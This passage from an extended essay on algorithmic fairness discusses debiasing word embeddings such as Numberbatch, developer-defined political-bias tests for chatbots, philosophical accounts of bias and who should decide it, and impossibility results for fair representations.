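Bolukbasi and colleagues used the real embedding to generate the 150 strongest analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y", before and after the correction, and asked American crowd workers whether each was a stereotype. The share of analogies that most of their raters called stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%. The embedding's answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Accuracy on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0%.

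The arithmetic is automatic, but people chose the ten pairs, the 218 words and the pairs to equalise. Equalising "grandmother" and "grandfather" erases a real difference, since only "grandfather" is also a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation. The word list is debatable in places too. "Vest" counts as neutral although its dictionary definition is a man's undergarment, while "handyman", "housewife", "ballerina" and "hostess" are allowed to keep their gender. After the correction, two of the analogies that crowd workers most often called stereotypes were "hostess" to "bartender" and "ballerina" to "dancer", so some of the remaining bias comes directly from the list.

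The list also shows why Bolukbasi and colleagues would ideally fit the words to each application. They had web search in mind, so they defined gendered words strictly and counted doubtful cases as neutral. Anyone who downloads the corrected embedding for another purpose gets one corrected with a list made for search. Bolukbasi and colleagues still recommend the corrected embedding as the default. They accept that the original associations could be useful statistics in special cases, but advise erring "on the side of neutrality" because of the risk of amplifying stereotypes.

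### An embedding released already corrected

Robyn Speer put this advice into practice with ConceptNet Numberbatch, a downloadable embedding that draws on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts about words. Since April 2017 its releases have included a built-in correction, which Speer based on hard debiasing and extended to several kinds of prejudice at once.

Speer's main reason is that ordinary practice spreads the bias. The July 2017 ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying* builds a program that scores sentences as positive or negative, taking the most typical option at every step. Speer downloaded GloVe, a well-known embedding trained on web pages, and used it to train a classifier on a public list of positive and negative words. The program scored "My name is Emily" at 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" at −0.47. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, and the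 same sentence with "Mexican" scored 0.39. The word list contained no names or cuisines, so the differences came from the embedding.

Speer then repeated the training with other embeddings and compared the scores of 153 names from four ethnic groups. The last column below shows the variation between the groups divided by the variation within them, so a lower figure is better.

| Embedding | Accuracy on positive and negative words | Differences between groups of names |
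|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

To apply the correction, the deployer only had to load a different file. Accuracy also rose, and Speer concluded that there is no trade-off between fairness and quality here. The comparison can't establish that, because Numberbatch was also built from different data than the other two, and better data could explain the higher accuracy. The bias test isn't independent either, since Speer's team used the same name lists to check Numberbatch while building it. Speer did not claim to have solved the problem, and noted that a small correlation between ethnicity and sentiment remained.

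A later post for Luminoso, a company that uses these embeddings to analyse customer feedback, adds an example of bias that an individual deployer might not think of. Pornography makes up a large share of the web, and ordinary words for people pick up associations from it. A hotel chain sorting guest reviews has no reason to suspect this and would presumably not want to investigate it. Luminoso removes what it can before clients see anything. The post also calls "de-biasing" an overpromise, because no algorithm can test for fairness and a model can still learn prejudice at a later stage. Luminoso aims to stop the embedding from being one of the sources of that prejudice.

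Developers often cannot foresee what people will do with a release. ConceptNet's announcement of a later version mentions an improvisation game, a system for retrieving pictures of daily life, and a program for understanding stories that combines Numberbatch with a theorem prover, a use ConceptNet's makers had not expected at all. A default correction applies to uses like these without anyone having to plan for them, but it also applies to uses for which it is wrong, such as the historian's.

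### What a classifier can still recover

Two years after the Numberbatch correction, *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that hard debiasing leaves most of the gender information in place. Gonen and Goldberg selected the 500 words that leaned most towards "he" and the 500 that leaned most towards "she" in the original Google News embedding. They then clustered the corrected vectors for these words into two groups without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction.

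They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original gender leaning of 88.9% of them from the corrected vectors, compared with 98.3% from the original vectors. A second method collects gender information in one number during training so that users can drop it. This method worked less well, and the classifier still identified the leaning of 96.5% of the words.

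Removing the gender direction leaves "nurse" no nearer to "she" than to "he", but still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which lost their gender leans at the same time. Bolukbasi and colleagues' figures suggest why the neighbours hardly change. Across 327 occupations, the average cosine between a word and the gender direction was only 0.08 in size. The gender direction therefore contributes roughly 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.006, to the similarity between two typical occupations, so removing it makes almost no difference. The rest of the similarity comes from the other contexts that the words share.

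Gonen and Goldberg argue that the main danger is a résumé classifier that learns from biased past decisions to prefer some implicitly gendered words, then extends that preference to words with similar vectors. This can happen even if "he" and "she" never appear. On this account, the gender direction is a way of measuring bias, and the main effect of erasing it is to make that measurement unreliable.

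McNamara and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the remaining protection. Gonen and Goldberg tested equal numbers of male- and female-leaning words, so 88.9% accuracy means an average error of 11.1%. A rule built on the corrected vectors could therefore select the two kinds of word at rates about 78 percentage points apart, compared with about 97 before the correction. The test used words rather than people, and only the most gendered words in the vocabulary, but a deployer that wanted to discriminate would lose little by starting from the corrected file.

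Defenders of a central standard can accept all of this and reply that it counts against a method, wherever someone applies it. A deployer that runs hard debiasing on its own copy gets the same weak result, and one that moves a few dozen words by hand leaves even more of the old pattern in place. Gonen and Goldberg could also run their test once, on files that the developers had published, and warn every user at the same time. Nobody could have done that for a thousand private corrections. (The same publicity comes with a risk, since every user of the file had the same fault until someone found it.)

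Supporters of a central standard can also point to fair representation methods, which train the encoding against a classifier that tries to guess the group, and so target the weakness that Gonen and Goldberg exposed. The stronger standard would require that no classifier can recover the group, rather than that neutral words are equally far from "he" and "she". It would be much harder to meet in an embedding, where gender is spread across many neighbouring words, and meeting it could remove a good deal of meaning.

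### Correcting the decision instead

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues thought even the milder correction removed too much. Their 2016 draft describes an AI system as perception followed by action, and they object that debiasing changes the perception when the problem is in the action. They write that this "fairness through blindness" has its place, but that it reduces accuracy and prejudice can return through proxies. Gonen and Goldberg's results later supported the warning about proxies.

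Their second argument is about who could write the standard. Ideas of prejudice change over time and differ between cultures. Psychologists have found that people stigmatise mental illness more than physical illness. The same pattern appears in word vectors studied by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who ask whether it is a prejudice and who decides whether to correct it. If a developer builds the answer into an embedding, that answer is also hard to revise, because copies stay in use after opinion changes.

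They also point out that one association can be harmful in one task and necessary in another, as the agency and the historian illustrate. So they want remedies fitted to each application, and an explicit component that stops the system from acting on some of what it has learned, much as people learn not to act on their first associations. Narayanan, one of the three, describes this in his Princeton CITP post *Language necessarily contains human biases* as a long-term research programme involving ethicists and experts in each field.

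Part of the argument rests on the draft's overstated claim that bias is identical to meaning, so that removing one must harm the other. In a comment on Narayanan's post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé asked whether "female" is really part of the meaning of "nurse" or only correlated with it, and Joanna Bryson, another of the three, conceded that equating all bias with meaning might be "going too far". In a later note on her blog, Bryson (2016) described the authors as "slightly mortified" by parts of the draft. However, in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, about the published version, Narayanan still advised against trying to sanitise language and called for an explicit way of deciding what is acceptable.

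The claim about accuracy is also too general. Hard debiasing left scores on the standard tests almost unchanged, and Numberbatch scored higher than uncorrected alternatives. But none of those tests measured what the historian wants to know, and correction does reduce accuracy there. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by publishing both versions, with the corrected one as the default.

Schmidt replied that telling engineers to consult ethicists before they change an embedding would amount to telling them to do nothing, and that nobody needs a professional ethicist to see that a program recommending jobs should not favour men. This argument works for clear cases but does not help with mental illness, where the difficulty is deciding what the right association would be.

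The objection also supports correction by each organisation less than it first appears to. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues are arguing about the stage at which to correct bias, and a central body can set rules for decisions as well as for vectors. The four-fifths rule, for example, applies to employers' decisions regardless of which embedding they use.

### Political bias as developers define it

Chatbot developers now correct mainly their models' outputs, using standards they set themselves. In late 2025, for example, two leading companies published their definitions and tests of political bias within five weeks of each other.

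OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five things as bias in ChatGPT's answers:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreement about facts
- amplifying the political slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate and the user did not ask for only one
- declining a political question without a valid reason

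The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic worded in five ways, from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. The worst score among OpenAI's older models was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones.

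Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for bias by comparing a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican policy. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether both answers in a pair are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Two further measures are how often the model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses. For even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

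Some chatbots would score differently under the two definitions. A chatbot that warmly agreed with every user could do well on Anthropic's main measure because it would help both sides equally, although the measure of opposing views might show the problem. OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying each user's slant. Another chatbot might, on request, write a rich essay for one party and a thin one for the other. Anthropic's paired prompts are designed to catch this, but OpenAI's test could miss it because it grades answers one at a time and excuses one-sidedness that the user asked for.

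In both cases the developer defined bias, wrote the test and used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This is good evidence that different graders can apply the definition consistently, but it can't show that the definition is right. Anthropic says that no agreed definition of political bias exists.

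A standard based on users' opinions could give a different answer. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in how language models discuss contentious topics. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any sign of political bias. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. But a reader who perceives a slant may be objecting to something outside OpenAI's five items.

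Anthropic published its test for other developers to use and called for a shared industry standard, for much the same reasons of comparison and audit that apply to embeddings. But it does not impose its own standard on every deployer, and businesses that build on Claude through its API may configure it to reflect their own values if they follow Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings that let people and organisations change ChatGPT's tone but "don't change the facts". A deployer with no view on political bias gets the developer's default. One that wants a slanted product on Claude is limited by contract, whereas McNamara and colleagues' bank would lack the information it needed.

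## Does bias depend on the use or on who is choosing?

Powell and colleagues wrote that local correction negates the question of who decides what counts as bias. Their best evidence is about use, since a prison library and a biology archive want opposite things from the vector for "cell". But knowing what two libraries need doesn't tell us who may choose for them, and three claims are easy to run together here:

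- The use claim: the right standard varies with what the representation is for.
- The chooser claim: the right standard is whatever the party making the choice believes it to be.
- The authority claim: a particular party, such as the deployer, is entitled to choose.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that bias depends on the use, and even the inventors of hard debiasing accept it. The disagreement is over how much follows from it.

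### What follows from a difference in use

Suppose someone searches for pictures of a "nurse", and 870 of the first 1,000 results show women. Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2021), in *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data*, use this example to argue against removing bias automatically. An even split might be better if the results are used in job applications, but it would mislead someone studying the profession, who could conclude that nursing has no gender imbalance. This fits the use claim, since whether the skew should be corrected depends on what the results are for.

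Demartini and colleagues give the choice to the person searching. The search engine would display the two figures and let the user keep the ranking or apply a fairness policy. The company that runs the search engine, the deployer here, would supply the tools but would not make the decision. Demartini and colleagues share Powell and colleagues' view of use but give the decision to a different party.

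A central authority can also accept that bias depends on the use. A library floor has to bear more weight than a bedroom floor, so a building code can set a different figure for each without letting the owners choose. A regulator could likewise write one rule for embeddings used by recruiters and another for those used by archives.

The use claim doesn't support the chooser claim either. Suppose two recruitment agencies fill the same nursing posts from the same applicants, using the same embedding. One removes the link between "nurse" and "she". The other's director thinks men make poor nurses and leaves it in. If the right standard depends on the use, it is the same for both agencies, and at least one of them is wrong. If it depends on who is choosing, neither can be wrong, and the director's low opinion of men is enough to make the ranking fair. Powell and colleagues don't seem to believe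 this, since their advice to involve several people would be pointless if a chooser could not be mistaken.

Human roles work in a similar way. A review in Public Discourse (2023) of a book on bias by the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly compares a parent with a lifeguard at a swimming pool. A parent who weighs her own child's safety impartially against everyone else's seems callous, but a lifeguard is hired to be impartial. The norm depends on the role rather than the person's opinions, so a lifeguard who believed that her friends' children should come first would be bad at the job.

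Authority is a separate matter again. A football referee has the authority to award a penalty and can still award one wrongly.

Local correction therefore lets the deployer decide. If someone at the agency chooses to keep the lean of "nurse", John stays below Mary on the shortlist. John may have a view about that, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to ask him. Splitting the decision among a thousand organisations doesn't change this, because all of them are deployers.

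### Departure from which norm?

Whether two deployers who disagree about bias can both be right depends partly on what bias is. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word neutrally for any deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. The percentages alone don't establish whether either is morally biased, because that depends on the right moral baseline and on how the imbalance arose.

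Sometimes a designer can meet a moral standard for bias only by violating a statistical one. For example, a system that allocates health care will influence the future population, so its designers might deliberately train it on unrepresentative data to avoid prolonging an unjust pattern.

This account resolves some disputes between deployers. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may be unbiased for driving in Pittsburgh but biased for driving across the United States, so a local taxi firm and a national delivery company could disagree about whether the car was biased and both be right. The same is true of the library and the recruitment agency in the "nurse" example.

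The two agencies share a use but disagree about which moral standard governs hiring. Danks and London's definition can't settle that disagreement. They discuss a car that has to divide risk between its passengers and the people outside it. Some people think every life should count equally, and others think passengers may come first, so somebody will call the car biased whatever its designers choose. Danks and London treat these as questions of value that technology cannot entirely answer.

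Kelly (2022) holds in *Bias* that objectionable bias is a systematic departure from an objective norm. A referee who favours one team, for example, departs from a norm of impartiality. Many such biases violate what Kelly calls symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike. Under this requirement, two equally qualified nurses should get the same score whatever their first names.

If the norms are objective, adopting a standard does not make it right, and an organisation can be biased in what it chooses to call bias. At most one of the two agencies is right about "nurse", but it may be difficult to find out which. Kelly points out that our views about who is biased on a topic depend on our views of the topic itself, so each agency will tend to see the other as biased. People also tend to overlook their own biases while noticing other people's.

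Kelly argues that a person who is in fact unbiased is generally better placed to resist such doubts than a biased person. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Bias*, a critic answers with the example of a man who has an innate sense of north but no evidence that he has it. He points north every time he is blindfolded, yet he has no better reason to trust himself than someone who guesses correctly. Even if Kelly is right about what an unbiased person may believe, an agency that is unbiased but can't show it gives others no reason to let it choose.

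The same critic doubts that every systematic departure from a norm is bias. A basketball referee might always blame the attacker for collisions that are the defender's fault under the rules. If he does this equally to both teams, he seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly replies that he is proposing a theoretically useful notion that is close to the ordinary one but may differ from it in marginal cases. The distinction matters for embeddings because many of their faults, such as the muddled vector for "bank", favour no one. A deployer's right to repair such a fault is much less controversial than its right to decide how "nurse" should relate to "she".

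Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker argues in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that it does not, while Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that not all non-evaluative uses are misuses. If Berker is right, calling the historian's accurate record of "nurse" biased implies that something is wrong with it. A developer that announces it has removed "bias" from an embedding would then be criticising everyone who wanted the original.

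### One gap, two readings

Even people who agree on a use and care equally about fairness can read the same skew in opposite ways. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, trace this to a gap between what a decision-maker wants to know and what anyone can measure. An employer wants to know how well each applicant would do the job, but has only grades, interview scores and years of experience. Friedler and colleagues call the qualities the employer wants to know about the construct space, and the measurements the observed space. Nobody can see the construct space directly, so every method for making decisions fair relies on an assumption about it.

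One assumption is "what you see is what you get": measurements reflect people as they are. Formally, if p and q are two people and g turns a person into a set of measurements, then for every pair

|d(p, q) − d(g(p), g(q))| ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between two people or two sets of measurements, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. People differ on paper about as much as they differ in ability.

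The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the groups have nearly the same distribution of underlying ability, whatever the measurements show. Formally, one group's distribution in the construct space can be turned into the other's with less than a small amount ε of shifting. Under this assumption, a large gap in the measured data must come from how ability was measured.

In the earlier invented example, an employer judged 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B to be qualified. If the assessment reflects people as they are, the gap is a real difference in the applicants' qualifications, and choosing 40 from each group would be unfair to qualified applicants from A.

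If the two groups are in fact equally qualified, and 50 is the right figure for A, the assessment has missed 20 qualified people in B. An employer who hires exactly the people rated qualified then hires all the qualified applicants in A but only 60% of them (30 out of 50) in B.

Friedler and colleagues prove that this conflict arises more generally. If measurements can be trusted, it is fair to treat people with similar measurements similarly and unfair to force equal outcomes between groups. If the measurements are distorted and the groups are in fact equal, treating people with similar measurements similarly causes discrimination, which equal outcomes would prevent. Two deployers who disagree about which case applies can therefore each correct an embedding carefully and still introduce bias by the other's standard. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019)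 argues that disputes over whether to measure fairness for individuals or for groups are really disputes between these two views of the world.

Equal outcomes may still miss the people the assessment wrongly rejected. If it marked everyone in B down by the same amount, the next ten people on B's list are among the 20 it overlooked, and hiring 40 from B would include those ten. If it overlooked people at random, ten more hires from the 70 rejected would include only about three of the 20. B would get a larger share of the jobs, but most of the extra jobs would go to people it had rightly rejected.

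Data rarely show which assumption is true. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups who reoffend equally often, but police are much more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime. It notes that the true rate of reoffending typically can't be measured, so anyone who looks only at the arrest records will find a difference between the groups.

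Friedler and colleagues say that the choice of assumption depends heavily on the task and also on the designer's beliefs. The second half of this looks like the chooser claim, but it mixes two kinds of belief. A college admissions office might trust its exams, or might think that culturally loaded questions distort them. That is a belief about the exams, and research can show it to be false. (Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African American candidates.)

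Another office might want admission to act as a social equaliser. It could accept that applicants from poorer families are less well prepared and still treat the groups as equal, because it thinks nobody should lose a place because of a bad local school. No study of the exam could refute this view, because it concerns what the college owes its applicants. But the office could hold it sincerely and still be wrong, and the applicants may disagree.

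Leaving the data unchanged still involves a choice. A later version of the argument, *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, states that accepting training data as given implies that the data contains no structural bias and that reproducing the data would be just. An agency that never inspects its embedding has made both assumptions, probably without noticing.

The same framework explains why the library and the agency can reasonably treat "nurse" differently. The historian wants to know how newspapers wrote, and an embedding trained on newspapers measures that fairly directly. The agency wants to know who would be a good nurse, and the pronouns newspapers used are a poor guide to that. Their different purposes justify the different treatment, so neither has to appeal to its own opinions. The two agencies can't justify their disagreement this way, because both want to know who would be a good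 nurse.

### When reasonable people disagree

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, considers a bank whose automated system refuses someone a loan. The customer asks why, and the bank explains how the system works and why it suits the purpose. She understands the explanation but rejects it because she disagrees with the bank's idea of fairness. Binns asks whose standards should prevail and finds both simple answers unsatisfactory. Choosing the bank's would make the explanation a formality, while choosing the customer's would mean that anyone with unusual principles could overturn even an accurate and responsible decision.

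Local correction, with the deployer as final judge, is the first of these answers. Binns instead proposes public reason, the idea from political philosophy that people should justify the rules they impose on one another by principles that all reasonable people could share. The bank could appeal to equality of opportunity, for instance, but not to a religious doctrine. Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, objects that a society's implicit moral assumptions need auditing. The objection has some force, since a principle everyone accepts can still contain a shared prejudice. For example, many people a century ago would have agreed that nursing was women's work.

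Wong, in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that because people disagree about what fairness is, there must be a procedure for deciding between their views. His main example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, defended it by arguing that a given score meant roughly the same risk for black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased because, among people who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants medium or high risk more often than white ones. Both sides could cite accurate figures because they defined fairness differently.

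Wong draws on Arvind Narayanan's observation that different fairness measures represent different people's interests. A judge wants to know how often a high-risk label is correct, while a defendant wants to know the chance of being wrongly given that label. Choosing between the measures therefore decides who bears the risk of error. Wong appeals to a principle from democratic theory that people significantly affected by a decision should have a say in it, directly or through others. Wong also notes that many moral philosophers think it wrong to impose serious risks on people without their consent.

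Since reasonable people will go on disagreeing about the outcome, Wong looks for a procedure that the losers could accept. He adapts four conditions that Norman Daniels and James Sabin devised for rationing health care:

- The decision-maker publishes its choice and its reasons.
- The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, which usually means hearing from a wide range of those affected.
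- People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can revise it.
- A public body makes sure that all this happens.

To meet the first condition, the recruitment agency would have to tell applicants in plain language what it did to "nurse" and who is likely to gain or lose. The Navigator's log would not be enough, because applicants never see it. Developers don't automatically do better. A company that publishes its definition of political bias partly meets the first condition, but publishing it doesn't give anyone a right of appeal.

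The second condition is vaguer than the others, and critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded". Wong favours a more precise version by the philosopher Gabriele Badano, under which decision-makers choose the option that is most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. The agency would then focus on the applicants with the most to lose rather than on its average client.

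Respect for disagreement can also limit what a central standard may demand. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that to call an algorithm biased in a law, guideline or campaign is to demand that somebody change it. They consider such a demand legitimate only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. They imagine a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority, a difference that disappears after allowing for income, assets, education and credit history. Discrimination at school and at work has caused the group differences in these factors. Some people would call the algorithm biased because it worsens an unjust inequality, and others would say it accurately predicts who will repay.

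*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* gives a second example, which shows what would pass its test. Trained staff detect 90% of serious cases of a diabetic eye disease. An algorithm detects 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. It helps both groups and widens the gap between them, so egalitarians would object and others reasonably might not. But if the first group's figure were 89%, its members would get worse care than without the algorithm. Egalitarians, libertarians and most people in between could agree that using it on them was wrong.

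On this argument, a central standard should be a minimum that covers such clear cases and leaves the rest open. But the test is demanding and applies unevenly. Campaigners must satisfy every reasonable critic before they call the bank's algorithm biased, while the bank can keep using it on people who reasonably think it unjust. A rule meant to stop some people from imposing contested values on others should presumably apply to lenders too.

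### Why the deployer rather than the developer?

The applicants chose neither the embedding nor the agency's correction of it. They also can't be expected to agree with either organisation, and Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) conclude in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* that it matters who defines responsible AI. A deployer therefore seems to have no more standing than a developer to decide for applicants. A legislature has a better claim than either, at least where the applicants can vote in its elections.

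Some local decisions do belong to the people they affect. The historian uses the library's search tool and bears the consequences, so she is the right person to decide whether to switch the correction off. A patients' association that ran an embedding for its own members might be in a similar position. These cases support giving the choice to the people affected, but in hiring and lending those people are usually neither users nor members. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, distinguishes between democratising the use of AI, its development and its governance. An editing tool such as the Navigator lets more organisations shape a representation, but gives applicants no part in governing it.

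Defenders of the deployer have three replies, based on accountability, ownership and expertise.

The first is that the deployer is the party people can hold to account. A rejected applicant knows the agency's name and can complain to it, but has probably never heard of the developer. It would also be unfair to hold the agency responsible for a skew while forbidding it to fix it. This is a good reason to give deployers some room to make corrections. But on Binns's definition, one party is accountable to another only if it owes that party a justification and may face a sanction if the justification is inadequate. If the agency also decided what counts as adequate, no justification it gave could fail. So holding deployers to account requires a standard they don't control. Wong adds that private companies answer directly to their shareholders and only indirectly to everyone else.

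Ownership gives the deployer only a limited right to decide what counts as bias. Muralidharan and colleagues accept that a chief executive who judges her own company's algorithm too biased to use is not imposing her will on anybody. That reasoning would let a deployer hold itself to a stricter standard than the public one. It doesn't cover an executive who judges the algorithm acceptable and uses it, because she imposes the results on applicants. Ownership doesn't favour deployers over developers either, since the developer owned the embedding first and could claim the same right to decide what to release.

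The appeal to expertise is the most persuasive of the three. Danks and London say that any assessment of bias must start from a thorough understanding of the system's role in its setting and of the ethical and legal norms that apply there. They warn that a system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic may allocate care badly because it assumes resources the clinic lacks. The clinic's staff are likely to notice this before the developer does. If Kelly is right that norms are objective, this knowledge is valuable because it helps people judge bias correctly.

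But knowing the clinic well doesn't settle how to divide scarce care among its patients. Danks and London say that when statistical accuracy conflicts with a moral or legal norm, choosing between them requires looking beyond the technology and even its local users. The patients also know things that the staff may not, such as which of them can't afford a day off work for a second appointment. A body that wrote the clinic's standard without asking either group would probably get it wrong, and one that asked only the staff would miss what only the patients know.

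## Can one representation be fair for every use?

No developer can know every clinic, bank and recruiter that will use its representation, but it might hope to remove group information so thoroughly that no deployer could misuse what was left. Zemel and colleagues hoped for this from the first fair representation, in 2013. They expected that anyone could apply any ordinary learning method to a good encoding and get fair decisions.

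Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful encoding can be fair for every use. They consider a producer that replaces each person's record with a code and a user that sees only the codes, so two people with the same code must get the same decision. The producer wants to promise that the user's decisions will be fair, whatever rule the user applies. They show that this promise can fail when either the population or the task changes.

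### When the population changes

Suppose a credit bureau gives every loan applicant code 1 or code 0, and a bank approves everyone with code 1. At this bank, half the applicants in group A and half in group B have code 1, so it approves 50% of each group and meets demographic parity exactly.

A second bank uses the same bureau encoding and the same approval rule in a town where many people in group B have recently lost their jobs. Here 80% of A and 30% of B have code 1, so the gap in approval rates is 50 percentage points.

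The change has to be in the make-up of the groups, not their sizes, because parity, as Lechner and colleagues define it, compares the approval rate within one group with the rate within the other. Their example obscures this by using a training set of 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants. If about half of the 80 and half of the 37 have code 1, the gap is still roughly zero.

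According to the theorem, any rule that approves some people and refuses others will produce the largest possible gap in approval rates between the two groups in some population. The proof takes one person whom the rule approves and one from the other group whom it refuses. Such a pair must exist, since otherwise the rule would treat everyone alike. If half the population is like the first person and half is like the second, the rule approves all of one group and none of the other. The only encoding that allows no such rule gives everybody the same code, so it can't be used to decide anything.

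This population is absurdly extreme, and the theorem doesn't tell a bank how badly an ordinary change would affect it. Simple arithmetic gives a limit:

new gap ≤ certified gap + shift in A + shift in B

A group's shift is the most that the share of its members approved could change under any single rule. In the example, A shifted by 30 points and B by 20, which accounts for the whole gap of 50. If each group had shifted by 2 points, a certified gap of 5 points could have grown to 9 at most. A certificate from one bank is therefore of some use at a similar bank, but somebody has to check how similar the banks are, and only the second bank has its applicants' records.

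McNamara and colleagues' limit could make an encoding look safer than it was, because it relied on a guesser trained on a limited sample. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an improved certificate that lets the producer choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. The method trains an adversary to guess the group from the codes, tests it on separate data, and calculates how large the gap could plausibly be. If the encoding fails the test, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of releasing the encoding. Six earlier methods either exceeded the chosen limit with a probability of at least 10% or gave less accurate predictions. But the calculation assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the data, so it gives no protection at the second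 bank. It also assumes that the trained adversary is the best possible one.

### When the task changes

Equalised odds depends on who is truly qualified, which depends on the task. Suppose the credit bureau also sells its encoding to a landlord looking for tenants who will stay at least two years. The table shows an invented population with 100 people in each group.

| Group | Repay and stay | Repay and leave | Default and stay | Default and leave |
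|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Suppose the encoding lets the bank pick out exactly the people who will repay, and the landlord exactly those who will stay. If both do so, neither makes any errors, so both meet equalised odds.

But the landlord can still use the bank's rule. Of the people who would stay, 30 of the 50 in A pass the rule (60%), compared with only 20 of the 50 in B (40%). The same gap appears among those who would leave, so the landlord's choices break equalised odds by 20 points. This misuse is plausible because many landlords check their applicants' credit. The bureau can prevent this misuse only by removing information that the bank needs.

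With these figures, the opposite swap would be harmless, because a bank that lent to likely long-term tenants would approve half of the good borrowers and half of the bad ones in each group. Lechner and colleagues prove that both swaps can be harmless only if the two groups succeed equally often at each task. For the error rates to match in both directions, the ratios between the four columns must be the same for A as for B. Since each row adds up to 100, the rows must then be identical, and the groups would have to repay at the same rate, but here the rates are 60% and 40%.

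No encoding can allow perfect accuracy on two different tasks in one population and also guarantee equalised odds for every rule a user might apply. The exceptions are when success rates are equal and, trivially, when the two tasks are exact opposites. For example, an encoding that records only whether someone will repay also serves a user who wants to predict default.

Predictive parity, another fairness measure, can fail even when a representation is used for a single task. It holds when the people approved from each group are equally likely to succeed, and Northpointe defended its reoffending scores on similar grounds. A user can always approve everyone, in which case the share who succeed in each group is that group's overall success rate. If those rates differ, no encoding can guarantee predictive parity.

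### Who the encoding has to guard against

These promises cover every possible rule, including ones that only a hostile or careless user would choose. Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of user, who need different things from an encoding.

| User | What the encoding must provide | Demographic parity in a new population | Equalised odds on two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious: wants to exclude a group | Every rule is fair | No guarantee | No guarantee, apart from the trivial cases |
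| Accuracy-driven: ignores fairness | Every most-accurate rule is fair | No guarantee, because accurate rules reproduce differences in success rates | Holds if predictions are perfect, but may fail otherwise |
| Fairness-driven: wants fair and reasonably accurate decisions | At least one rule is both | Possible with local data, usually at some cost in accuracy | Possible if the encoding keeps enough information |

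The landlord who borrowed the bank's rule may not be malicious, but only a guarantee strict enough to hold against malicious users would have covered his use of it.

The needs of these users conflict. Adding information to an encoding never makes a malicious user less dangerous or a fairness-driven user worse off, because every decision rule that was available before is still available. A developer that removes a detail to hinder a lender who wants to exclude a group may also take it from a recruiter who would have used it to correct an unfair score. To choose well, the developer would have to know which kind of user it was supplying.

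When a user cares only about accuracy, adding the same piece of information to a representation can make the user's decisions more or less fair, depending on what else the representation includes. Suppose 70 out of every 100 people in each of two groups, A and B, repay their loans, and a bank can't tell good borrowers from bad. Its most accurate rule is to approve everyone, which treats the bad borrowers in both groups alike. The representation's producer then adds a record of missed rent, which identifies all the bad borrowers in B and none in A. The bank starts refusing the bad borrowers in B while still approving those in A, so its error rates now differ between the groups. If the representation had already included unpaid phone bills that identified the bad borrowers in A, the bank would have been refusing bad borrowers only in that group, and adding the rent record would have closed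 the gap.

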